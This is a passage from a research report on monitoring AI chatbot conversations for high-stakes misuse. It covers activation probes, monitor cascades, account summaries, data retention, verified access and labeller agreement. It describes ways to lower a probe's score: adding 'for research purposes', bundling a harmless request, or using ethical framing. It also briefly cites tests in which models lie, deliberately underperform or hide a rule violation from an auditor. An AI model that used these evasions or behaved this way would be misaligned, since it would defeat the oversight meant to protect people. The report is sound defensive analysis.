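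The second defence is that the labels correlate with dangerous behaviour that other researchers had identified independently. McKenzie and colleagues compared GPT-4o's stakes scores with measures of deception by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Higher scores were associated with more deception on tests of lying and deliberate underperformance, but with less on a test where the model could hide a possible rule violation from an auditor. Two other tests showed no clear relationship. The researchers call these results "very unclear". Even a strong correlation would have shown only that the scores help predict when a model deceives, not that they identify the exchanges most likely to hurt someone.

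### How an attention probe combines tokens

The researchers tried six kinds of activation probe on Llama-3.3-70B, all at layer 31 of 80. A probe that averages over tokens gives each one equal weight, although most tokens in a message reveal nothing about its stakes. The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token.

For each token $s$, with activations $a_s$, the probe computes two numbers using two learned lists of weights, $\theta_v$ and $\theta_q$. The first, $v_s = \theta_v \cdot a_s$, measures how high-stakes the token seems. The second, $q_s = \theta_q \cdot a_s$, measures how much attention the token deserves. The probe turns the attention scores into shares $\alpha_s$ that add up to 1, and uses them to weight the stakes scores:

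$$\alpha_s = \frac{e^{q_s}}{\sum_t e^{q_t}}, \qquad p = \sigma\left(\sum_s \alpha_s v_s\right)$$

As before, $\sigma$ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1.

One of the paper's examples shows how the two numbers can pull apart. In a message that mentions a signal jammer and research purposes, the word "jammer" had a high stakes score, but "research" and "purposes" received the most attention, and the probe classified the message as low-stakes. To see how this works, suppose that "jammer" has a stakes score of 4 and each of the other two words has a score of −1. If all three counted equally, the average would be about 0.67 and the final score 0.66, on the high-stakes side. But if "jammer" receives 10% of the attention and the other words 45% each, the weighted average is −0.5 and the final score is 0.38. (The figures are invented.)

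This weighting is useful when the surrounding words accurately explain the request. It also gives people an easy way to avoid a flag, since anyone can add "for research purposes."

The probes that used every token performed best overall. A probe that used only the last token consistently performed poorly, which makes sense because the final word of a message rarely determines its stakes. The researchers chose the attention probe based on their development data, but a simpler probe that weights tokens by their stakes scores alone did slightly better on the final tests.

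### Detection, cost and the cascade

The attention probe's AUROC averaged about 0.92 across the six test sets, compared with more than 0.99 on new messages from the generator that produced its training data. Most of that drop came from switching to text from other sources. The probe scored 0.95 on HH-RLHF and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming, where it beat every language-model monitor except the largest, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. On Mental Health it did worse than nearly all the language-model monitors, and the researchers don't know why.

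It is unclear how far the probe lags behind the best monitor, the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, because one of the paper's appendices lists that monitor's average AUROC as 0.929 and another lists it as 0.970. Depending on which figure is correct, the gap is either barely noticeable or fairly large.

The difference is easier to see at strict thresholds. When each monitor could wrongly flag only 1% of low-stakes exchanges, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the prompted Llama-3.3-70B caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the other monitors could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They suggest using probes as a first filter with a false positive rate of 20% to 40%. This catches far more high-stakes cases, but the next check then has to process a large part of the low-stakes traffic.

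A developer might accept this because the attention probe needs far less computation than a language-model monitor. According to the paper's estimates, the probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, a million times as many, and one with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion. An outside firm that sees only the text can't save computation this way, because it has no activations to reuse.

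A cascade saves much less computation because the language-model monitor still does most of the computing. When a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters rechecked only the 40% of exchanges nearest the median probe score, the AUROC was the same as when that model checked all of them. The cascade typically matched the larger monitors' performance with a half to a third of the computation. It also came close to beating the prompted Llama-3.3-70B while using less computation.

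The two monitors in a cascade don't have to be equally good. A fine-tuned model with only 1 billion parameters did worse than the probe alone, yet adding it to the probe improved the results, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. But adding a prompted model of the same size made the results considerably worse than the probe's alone.

The researchers advise against using their routing rule in a real deployment, where a high-stakes flag would instead send an exchange for further processing. The rule would also work poorly if high-stakes exchanges were rare. On a test set that is half high-stakes, the median exchange lies near the boundary between the two classes, where doubtful cases tend to be. If only 1% of live exchanges were high-stakes, the median exchange would be clearly harmless, so a cascade that rechecked the middle 40% of scores would use its second monitor on ordinary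 chats and never recheck the exchanges with the highest scores.

### Where the probe goes wrong

The researchers wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand to look for failures. In one, a user had gone out through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery and wondered whether this was "extremely wrong". The probe classified the message as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". The filter for telltale words had evidently not removed their influence on the probe.

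Other wording made the probe score serious content too low. Jokes sometimes had this effect, and ethical language could disguise an unethical request, as in a prompt that advocated "responsible money laundering". Calling a wound "minor" sometimes lowered the score even when the situation was grave. Adding a harmless request could also mask a serious one. A prompt that asked for instructions for harassing people in the street scored lower because it first asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona. These failures matter more for misuse than the food delivery example does, because someone trying to avoid detection can produce them on purpose.

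Missing context caused errors that no change of wording would fix. In ToolACE, a user might ask an automated assistant for a share price, which is usually trivial but becomes high-stakes if the assistant supplies real-time prices to a trading company. The probe missed many such cases, and McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to deployment details missing from the text. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o labelled the cases from the same text, so either it used a clue that the probe missed or its labels were guesses.

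The probe also raised many false alarms on very short social media posts, such as "What's the schedule?". It might therefore flag the question about the school entrance simply because the question is short, without detecting any danger.

Some of the probe's apparent mistakes are mistakes only if GPT-4o's labels are correct. Among the false alarms, the paper lists a post whose writer says that depression makes them want to kill themself, but also describes venting as a way to cope and thanks people for reading. It counts as a false alarm only because GPT-4o labelled it low-stakes, though many people would consider it high-stakes.

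### Why live traffic would be harder

The researchers dropped the exchanges that GPT-4o scored from 4 to 7, which made the test easier than monitoring a real service, where a monitor has to score those exchanges too. Suppose a monitor is tested only on 100 clearly high-stakes exchanges and 100 clearly low-stakes ones, and it ranks every high-stakes exchange above every low-stakes one. Its AUROC is 1, and it catches every high-stakes case with no false alarms.

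If the test set also includes 200 borderline exchanges, half of them truly high-stakes, and the monitor ranks them in random order between the clear cases, the AUROC falls only to about 0.88. But at a threshold that allows false alarms on 1% of the low-stakes exchanges, or two out of 200, the monitor now catches only about 102 of the 200 high-stakes ones. Its recall falls from 100% to 51%, although it does as well as before on the clear cases. Developers also most need help with the borderline exchanges, since a competent reviewer can handle the obvious ones.

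Balancing the classes inflates precision instead. At the strict threshold, about 98% of the probe's flags would be correct on a balanced set, but only about 30% would be correct if one exchange in 100 were high-stakes.

A small test set also makes the strict threshold unreliable. MTS Dialog has only 43 low-stakes conversations, so one false alarm is a rate of 2.3%, and a limit of 1% allows none. A single odd conversation can therefore determine how many high-stakes cases the monitor appears to catch.

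Balancing also makes it look easier to adapt a probe to a new service. McKenzie and colleagues report that, on the four test collections that had separate development examples, adding 32 of these examples raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. Half of the added examples were high-stakes, so the set of 32 included 16. To find 16 high-stakes exchanges in traffic where they make up 1%, a developer would have to label about 1,600 randomly chosen exchanges.

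In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) make a similar criticism of earlier studies with little data, including this one. Those studies shrank both classes together or used only a mild imbalance, whereas a developer is likely to have a handful of dangerous examples and thousands of harmless ones. In their experiments on detecting spam and dishonesty with ten or fewer positive examples, using all the available negative examples raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by about 9 percentage points on spam and 3 on dishonesty. They didn't test high-stakes exchanges, but their result suggests that developers shouldn't discard ordinary traffic just to balance a training set.

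### What studies in 2026 add

Bajwa and Poesio reused part of the training data and the HH-RLHF test set with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Their attention probe reached an AUROC of 0.996 on held-out messages of the same kind as its training data, but only 0.755 on HH-RLHF, where the original probe had scored 0.95. A probe that averaged over tokens scored slightly higher on HH-RLHF, at 0.774.

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size is the most plausible explanation. It probably isn't the main one, because when McKenzie and colleagues trained their own probe on the same 8-billion-parameter model, it still averaged 0.887 across all six test sets. Bajwa and Poesio also used less training data, a compressed version of the model and a different layer, and they left formatting tokens out of the calculation. They didn't test how much each change mattered. Multi-turn conversations like those in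 HH-RLHF may make a probe more sensitive to such choices, since the training data consists of single messages. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also reports problems with long and multi-turn inputs.

Checkervarty (2026) reports a more encouraging result in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. Checkervarty kept four of the original test sets but had four other language models write new training conversations. When the prompts for these conversations described the kinds of exchange in the test sets, a probe on Google's Gemma-3-27B stopped improving noticeably after 110 to 170 examples. Probes that detect whether a chatbot followed an instruction needed at least 350.

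High-stakes probes need so little data because what they learn from one kind of conversation carries over to others. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind, such as conversations between doctors and patients, and tested them on the others. The high-stakes probes had an AUROC of 0.98 on generated conversations and 0.87 on samples from the original collections, compared with only 0.80 and 0.59 for instruction-following probes.

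This is good evidence for the broad view, because it suggests that one monitor can cover many kinds of serious situation without separate training for each. But some of this success might come from detecting a general tone of gravity or urgency, which would transfer just as well. The test labels also came from GPT-4o, so the experiment can't show whether the probes found the exchanges that would worry a human investigator. Probes trained directly on examples from the test collections reached 0.981, so the original probe's lower scores there were due more to its training data than to any limit on what a probe can detect.

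The developer also has to keep the probe working as the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained a high-stakes probe on a separate set of templated messages and left it unchanged while two smaller models went through routine updates. The median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but the median fall in recall at a 1% false positive rate was nearly 12 percentage points. Across all the monitors in the study, compressing a model did little damage, while fine-tuning it often did a great deal. Duan could usually recover the lost performance without new labels by realigning the new activations with the old ones. A developer would first have to notice the problem, though, and could easily miss it by checking only AUROC.

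## Can the text of a conversation show the stakes?

### One question after three histories

The question about the school's east entrance could end three different conversations. In one, a parent has been asking for lunch ideas and has mentioned a late meeting. In another, a novelist has spent a month drafting a thriller about a school shooting. In the third, a teenager has written that his classmates will regret humiliating him. Since the wording of the question is identical in all three, any difference in the labels has to come from the earlier messages.

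| View | Parent | Novelist | Teenager who wrote of revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of the possible harm | Low | Low | Low |
| Help the answer gives | Low | Low | Low |
| Intent to act soon | Low | Unclear | High |
| Any serious consequence | Low | Unclear | High |

The scale and uplift labels are low for all three users, but different earlier messages could change them. If those messages were about releasing a nerve agent, the question would rank high under the scale view. If the user had planned everything except how to get in, the answer might add some uplift.

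The other two views depend heavily on the history, and the novelist is the hardest case for both. A month of drafts and plot problems looks like work on a book, but someone planning an attack can also call the plan fiction, as reports about the Tumbler Ridge account suggest.

Bayes' rule shows how much a history should change a reviewer's mind. Let $A$ mean that the user is planning an attack, and let $h$ be what the history contains. Then

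$$\frac{P(A \mid h)}{P(\text{not } A \mid h)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(h \mid A)}{P(h \mid \text{not } A)}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 100,000 people who ask about the entrance is planning an attack, and that half of these attackers have written about revenge, compared with one in 1,000 of everyone else. Attackers are then 500 times as likely as the others to have written about revenge. If a user has written about revenge, the chance that they are an attacker rises about 500-fold, to about 1 in 200. About 199 of every 200 such users would still be harmless.

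By the same formula, a bare claim is weak evidence, because anyone can type "this is for my novel". If attackers typed it as often as other people did, the ratio would be 1 and a reviewer would learn nothing from the claim. Finished chapters are better evidence, because few attackers would bother to write them.

OpenAI now avoids judging such claims for one kind of request. Constantin reports that, under rules OpenAI announced in October 2026, ChatGPT will give users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking, and will not reconstruct how an attacker got his weapons. The novelist loses some research help, though an attacker may find the missing details elsewhere. A uniform rule like this is easy to apply when deciding what to answer, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide whether the person asking is dangerous.

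### What the words leave out

A transcript can lack at least five facts that affect the stakes: who the user is, whether their claims are true, what they already know, what happens outside the chat, and what other requests came from the account.

A user's identity can change the meaning of a request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or from someone who wants to break into a system that runs it. Developers can estimate some facts about a user from behaviour. OpenAI estimates age this way, and adults whom it mistakes for teenagers can prove their age through an outside verification company. But behaviour is a poor guide to other facts, such as whether a person asking about a school entrance has a child at the school.

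False claims are difficult to detect when the request is ordinary. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to look for German instruments that measure magnetic fields. He said his customer needed them for civilian biomedical work. Anthropic concluded that his purchases were probably for Russian government and defence customers, though it couldn't confirm this for every order. His requests for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers each looked ordinary.

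A user's existing knowledge matters most under the uplift view. In the four weapons-development cases in the same report, the users already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. A labeller who saw only one of their coding questions might have mistaken an engineer for a student.

Developers can see events outside the chat only if the user mentions them. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then test-fired one. The test apparently failed, which Anthropic could tell because the group came back within hours to find out why. The group had also built simulation tools that worked without Claude, so it could have continued without Anthropic seeing the work.

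Some users deliberately leave facts out. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a scientist redesigning toxins for a national research programme asked Claude to keep a toxin's identity vague in progress reports. Anthropic argues that users who openly state malice are often unsophisticated, since more capable ones would know not to. If so, text reveals the most about careless users. That may be enough for many cases of planned violence, where attackers often tell someone about their plans, but it is a serious weakness in detecting weapons programmes.

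Even an honest user may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. If they had used a chatbot and answered every question truthfully, their conversations would still not have revealed the programme's aim.

### Harm spread across many exchanges

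The clearest example in Anthropic's report of evidence scattered across conversations is a fraud. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, though Claude played about three-quarters of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the way the apps made money was visible in any single exchange. That may be slightly too strong, because Claude's reasoning did identify the harm in a few of the sampled exchanges. Even so, most of the chats contained little that a monitor could have flagged by judging each one alone.

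The same problem arose in a spying operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers used Claude's programming tool against about thirty organizations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic was highly confident that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, lists as GTG-1002. Individual tasks looked innocent without the wider purpose, because security staff also inspect networks and test them for weaknesses.

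One sign was the speed of the requests, not their wording. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, far faster than a person could type. Legitimate automated tools can also work at this speed, so speed alone doesn't prove misuse, but it can help an investigator decide where to look. Anthropic then took ten days to work out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them.

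A third case allows a rough comparison between requests that reveal their purpose and requests that don't. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was developing spying software, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the work was spread over smaller sessions. Anthropic gave no refusal rate for those sessions, so the size of the difference is unknown.

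These cases show that harm can be invisible in a single exchange, but not how often this happens. Anthropic chose them as its most notable and novel cases, and it could include only operations it had eventually noticed.

### Summarizing what an account has done

Reading every conversation in an account would take too long, so developers have turned to summaries. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described a system Anthropic had built to monitor Claude's use of computers. In their example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A reviewer couldn't tell which from one click, but might be able to from thousands of clicks on advertisements.

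The system first uses a language model to summarize each exchange, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, assigning a level of harm and citing particular exchanges. If a reviewer agrees that the pattern looks like a violation, they read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others, so they may notice if the cited ones are unrepresentative.

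Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals and rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for judging harm. These figures measure how faithful the summaries are, not how well the system finds harmful users. The team also measured the precision and recall of its harm classifications for whole accounts but published neither. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and parts for explosives, which its instructions hadn't specifically covered. Apart from known testers, though, the worst behaviour it had found by the time of the post was a limited amount of advertising spam, so the post contains little evidence about severe harm.

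Anthropic said at the time that it was extending the method to cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. It has since used account summaries in a larger study of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, with a summary for each. Anthropic concluded that orchestration, meaning how users coordinate an operation, now distinguishes high-risk from low-risk users better than technical skill does. A single request can show skill, but coordination is usually easier to see across many requests. Anthropic had already caught every account in the dataset, so the finding may not hold for accounts it missed.

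The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so an institution's name alone does not prove that the work is dangerous.

OpenAI uses summaries during ongoing conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes them in rare, high-risk situations, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. If the teenager wrote about revenge on Monday and asked about the entrance in a new chat on Thursday, such a note could connect the two messages.

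OpenAI tested this approach and related training on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations, and counted how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response.

| Test | Improvement: harm to others | Improvement: suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 16% | 50% |
| Across conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 52% | 39% |

The gains are encouraging but hard to interpret without a starting point. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 10% to 15%. OpenAI changed both the model's training and the information available to it, so the figures don't isolate the value of context. They also measure how ChatGPT replied, not whether a monitor would have flagged the user.

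In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because an error in a summary can affect later conversations. If a summary recorded the novelist's plot as a real plan, the novelist's next harmless question might look sinister. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between responses written with the summaries and without them. That is reassuring for most users, but it is weak evidence about the few whose summaries are wrong. The method covers self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI has said only that it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

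Account-level review reduces users' privacy even when the summaries are correct. A page that condenses months of someone's questions about illness, marriage and money can reveal more than any single chat. Sumers and colleagues put summaries under the same access restrictions as the original conversations, which limits who can read them but doesn't make them less revealing.

An account may also not correspond to one person. One account in Anthropic's biology cases belonged to a reseller who passed on messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a summary of the account would have mixed their purposes. Anthropic also linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was building attack drones, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. An investigator might need to read all nine to understand the group, but most of the material would have nothing to do with weapons.

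### Keeping conversations for longer

A monitor can compare this week's requests with last week's only if someone has kept last week's. Keeping them conflicts with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer doesn't keep a business customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this arrangement because they have promised to keep their clients' information confidential.

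Anthropic required businesses to accept 30-day data retention if they wanted to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that checking each exchange separately and then discarding it could not catch misuse spread over several sessions and accounts. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that many customers objected and that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. Anthropic announced a replacement less than three months after introducing the rule.

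Both companies now plan to search for patterns without letting their own staff read the conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for stolen credentials and for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It sends any flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them.

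OpenAI's version is called Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company will receive the category and severity of an alert but not the conversation. It can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer, who sees the full alert and can share the content to appeal. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August 2026.

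These designs work well when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's stolen credentials to plan an attack, the bank's security team has good reason to investigate and knows better than Anthropic what its employees normally do. But the designs work badly if the customer is the offender or profits from one. Anthropic found that a platform for life scientists in unsupported countries used a zero-retention service to hide content. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners. Such a partner might not act on a flag it receives.

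OpenAI keeps more power to act but acts on less information. Its reviewers can read a flagged ChatGPT conversation, but here only the customer's staff can read flagged conversations. Neither announcement explains whether the software can compare one customer's traffic with another's, which it would need to do to detect an operation spread across several companies.

Neither announcement includes detection results, so it isn't known how much misuse the longer view catches. Anthropic's own policy shows how hard the trade-off is. Anthropic had called separate checks insufficient, but while it introduces the new system, it is offering eligible organizations temporary zero retention on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for their internal business applications. For those customers, it is giving up some of the context it had considered necessary.

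Thirty days would also be too short for some cases. It could cover most of the thousands of messages that one bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report exchanged with Claude over several weeks, but the student in Finland who stabbed three girls had worked on his plan with a chatbot for months. Although the business rule wouldn't have applied to his account, his case shows that a window chosen for cyberattacks may miss slower plans.

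### Verifying who is asking

Developers can also get context by asking for it before a conversation starts. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which reduces refusals for security researchers who prove who they are. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April the programme's expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also added higher tiers, whose members can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse legitimate security work less often.

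According to OpenAI, verified users meet fewer classifier refusals when they look for software flaws or analyse malware, but safeguards still block stealing credentials and attacking other people's systems. Since June 2026, individual members using the most permissive models have also had to protect their accounts against phishing. Without that protection, a thief could take over a verified account and meet fewer refusals too.

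Biologists have similar programmes. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organizations to describe themselves and their proposed uses. A separate programme covers GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life-science research. Eligible organizations worldwide have been able to use it since 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Drawing on its biology cases, Anthropic similarly argues that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably identify intent in technical dual-use work. The classifier will therefore either block useful research or let dangerous research through, Anthropic reasons.

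By Bayes' rule, a verified claim is stronger evidence than an unverified one. An attacker can type "I'm a security researcher" as easily as a researcher can, but fewer attackers can pass a check of their identity and work. Such a check cannot establish what a verified person intends to do. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, so confirming their profession would not have answered Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic would have needed to know who funded and directed the research, and to decide which institutions it trusted.

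The main drawback is that these programmes exclude some legitimate users. OpenAI's cyber programme accepts individuals, but its biology programmes are for organizations, which leaves out a biologist who works alone. A researcher may also have good reasons to stay anonymous, for example when investigating a government's spyware. OpenAI warns that its more permissive cyber models may come with limits on zero data retention, particularly for people who reach them through another company's platform. A hospital's security team might therefore have to choose between a more permissive model and stricter confidentiality.

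OpenAI's February and April announcements contain no figures on how many applicants it rejected, how far refusals fell for approved users, or how many of those users misused their access. According to the April post, Codex Security, an OpenAI tool that scans code, contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws. That is good evidence that the models help defenders, but it doesn't show that the verification process separates defenders from attackers.

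Verification is also practical only where users belong to a recognizable profession. A developer can reasonably ask a virologist for proof of employment before helping with a pathogen, but it can't ask every parent to prove they have a child at a school before answering a question about the school's doors.

### Testing labels with and without context

A controlled comparison could show how much context helps labellers judge the stakes. A developer would prepare several versions of each case in a set: the last message alone, the full conversation, the conversation with a summary of the account's history, and the conversation with both that summary and the user's verified occupation. It would then assign the versions to labellers at random. Each labeller should see only one version of each case, because someone who has read the full history can't forget it before judging the message alone.

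The test would have to include cases from harmless users as well as harmful ones. Suppose it contains 100 of each, and labellers who see only the last message mark 40 of the harmful cases and 10 of the harmless ones as high-stakes. If seeing the history raises the harmful count to 80 and leaves the harmless count at 10, it has helped labellers tell the two groups apart. If the counts rise to 80 and 50, much of the effect may be that labellers have become more suspicious of everyone. Adding irrelevant conversations of the same length to some cases would show whether labellers become more suspicious just because they have more to read.

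The hardest part is knowing which cases were truly harmful. A developer could use its own investigators' conclusions, but the investigators had the full history, so labellers with the same history would be more likely to agree with them even if they were wrong. Evidence from outside the chat would be better, such as what the police found at someone's home or an employer's confirmation that a user was a security tester. Few cases have such evidence, and developers would need strong privacy protections before showing those cases to labellers.

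OpenAI could run part of this test by giving the same model the same risky conversations with and without safety summaries. It has published that comparison for everyday chats, but its results for risky conversations combine the effects of the summaries and training.

The answer will probably differ between the four views. Labels based on scale should change little when a message already names a dangerous pathogen, while labels based on intent should change a lot. If tests confirmed this, a developer could watch for the most dangerous subjects without building long histories of its users, and save account-level review for cases where intent matters.

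The same method could test how much history labellers need. Separate groups of labellers could judge each case using one day, 30 days or six months of messages. If the labels stopped improving after 30 days, developers would have little reason to keep conversations for longer on these grounds. If the labels kept improving, people who object to longer retention would know how many harmful cases labellers would miss under a shorter limit.

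## Who labels the stakes, and how well labellers agree

Labellers can disagree about a conversation even after reading all of it. If a teenager writes about revenge, a crowd worker might find the conversation alarming, a psychologist might see an unhappy boy with no plan, and a member of the company's policy staff might find that it breaks no rule. A monitor trained on one group's labels learns to reproduce that group's judgement, so a developer partly decides what counts as high-stakes when it chooses its labellers.

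### What each kind of labeller can judge

Developers pay crowd workers, usually through an online platform, to label large numbers of examples. These workers can judge how an ordinary reader would take a message, for instance as a threat or a joke. They generally can't judge whether a laboratory instruction works, so they may miss a dangerous answer written in dry technical language and flag a harmless one that mentions poison.

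Subject experts can make that technical judgement, and the uplift view depends on them. But people who know a subject well often find it hard to judge what a beginner can do. In the 2025 laboratory trial, experts and forecasters predicted far more success than the novices achieved. Experts also disagree with each other, as they did over chatbots' answers about biology. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work that more than 170 mental health experts helped with. The Star (2025) reports that the experts who rated the model's outputs agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

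A company's policy staff know what its rules are meant to catch, and they can often see an account's history. They are the right people to decide whether an exchange breaks a rule, but their judgement is a poor check on whether the rule is sensible. Their employer may also have reasons to want fewer flags or referrals.

Language models can apply a long rule to far more exchanges than people could read. But they sometimes react to alarming words, and different models can make the same mistakes because they learn from similar text. A model and people can also make the same mistake, even when their labels agree closely, as GPT-4o's did with the raters' in McKenzie and colleagues' study.

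| Labeller | Can judge | Tends to err by | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | How a message strikes ordinary readers | Missing technical danger; applying personal values | Any serious consequence |
| Subject experts | Whether an answer is correct and which obstacle it removes | Misjudging what a beginner could do with it | Help the answer gives; intent, if trained in threat assessment |
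| Policy staff | Whether an exchange breaks the company's rule | Taking the company's reading as the only one | Scale of harm, through topic lists |
| Language models | Whether many exchanges fit a long written rule | Reacting to alarming words; sharing other models' errors | Topic lists and other detailed rules |

### Why 98% agreement can be poor

Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 exchanges. Each flags 10 of them, but they have only two flags in common.

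| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| First reviewer doesn't flag | 8 | 982 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The reviewers agree on 984 exchanges, or 98.4%, but nearly all of these are exchanges that neither flagged. If each had picked 10 exchanges at random, they would on average both have flagged 0.01% of exchanges (1% × 1%) and both passed 98.01% (99% × 99%), so they would have agreed on 98.02% by chance.

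Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.984 - 0.9802}{1 - 0.9802} \approx 0.19$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each reviewer had instead flagged half of the exchanges, the same 98.4% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.97.

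Kappa can be unstable when flags are rare. If the reviewers had shared three flags instead of two, it would have risen from 0.19 to 0.29. The plain count is the most informative figure here. The reviewers agreed on two of the 18 exchanges that at least one of them flagged. A developer that publishes only percentage agreement on live traffic reveals almost nothing about its high-stakes labels.

The same effect appears in *MME-Safety* (2026), a safety test for models that process images as well as text. It compared GPT-4o's labels with the majority vote of human annotators. Kappa was only 0.63 on whether a response was relevant, despite high raw agreement, because most responses were relevant. GPT-4o matched the majority on severity levels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90. This is a strong result, but a majority vote hides disagreement among annotators, so the figure doesn't show how often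 individual annotators agreed with each other.

### What earlier datasets found

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) examined the disagreement that a majority vote hides. In the study, 123 raters in the United States judged the same 350 conversations, which other people had written to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. Each rater answered 16 safety questions, and a single "yes" made the rating unsafe.

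In-house trust and safety experts labelled the same conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of cases. Only the experts called the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the crowd did in 4%. The experts, who also write guidelines for raters, may have recognized violations that the crowd missed, or they may have been stricter than the public would want. The figures are consistent with both explanations. Many of the questions also concerned matters such as political bias or product endorsements, which have little to do with severe harm. Still, a developer that replaced its experts with a crowd majority vote could lose many of its "unsafe" labels.

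Labels also varied with raters' backgrounds. A follow-up study, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), found no clear difference between most racial groups, or between men and women, when race and gender were analysed separately. But among Asian raters, women reported fewer safety risks than men, while among White and South Asian raters, women reported more. A team that balanced its raters only by gender could therefore get different labels depending on the racial mix of the women and men it hired.

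A year later, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, published safety labels for 265,000 question-answer pairs and sorted the unsafe ones into three levels of severity. Minor harm is short-lived, and people can recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and may severely hurt individuals, so it needs professional or government intervention. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, and calls for national or international resources. By these definitions, a plan to kill one person would probably count as moderate. That fits the scale view, but the levels would be a bad guide to which cases the police should handle first.

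The study compared judgements by crowd workers, quality checkers, the project manager, researchers and GPT-4. Agreement between any two ranged from 82% (crowd workers and GPT-4) to 88% (the project manager and researchers). These figures may overstate how well independent labellers would agree, because the annotation system showed people GPT-4's suggested labels and reasons.

### Newer studies of disagreement

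Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) chose borderline cases for *PluriHarms*. They had a language model write versions of the same prompt that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, then selected 150 prompts, mostly from the middle of the range. A hundred raters in the United States scored every prompt from 0 to 100 and disagreed most about prompts of intermediate to high harm. One example asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents, a question that could come from a nurse or from someone in danger.

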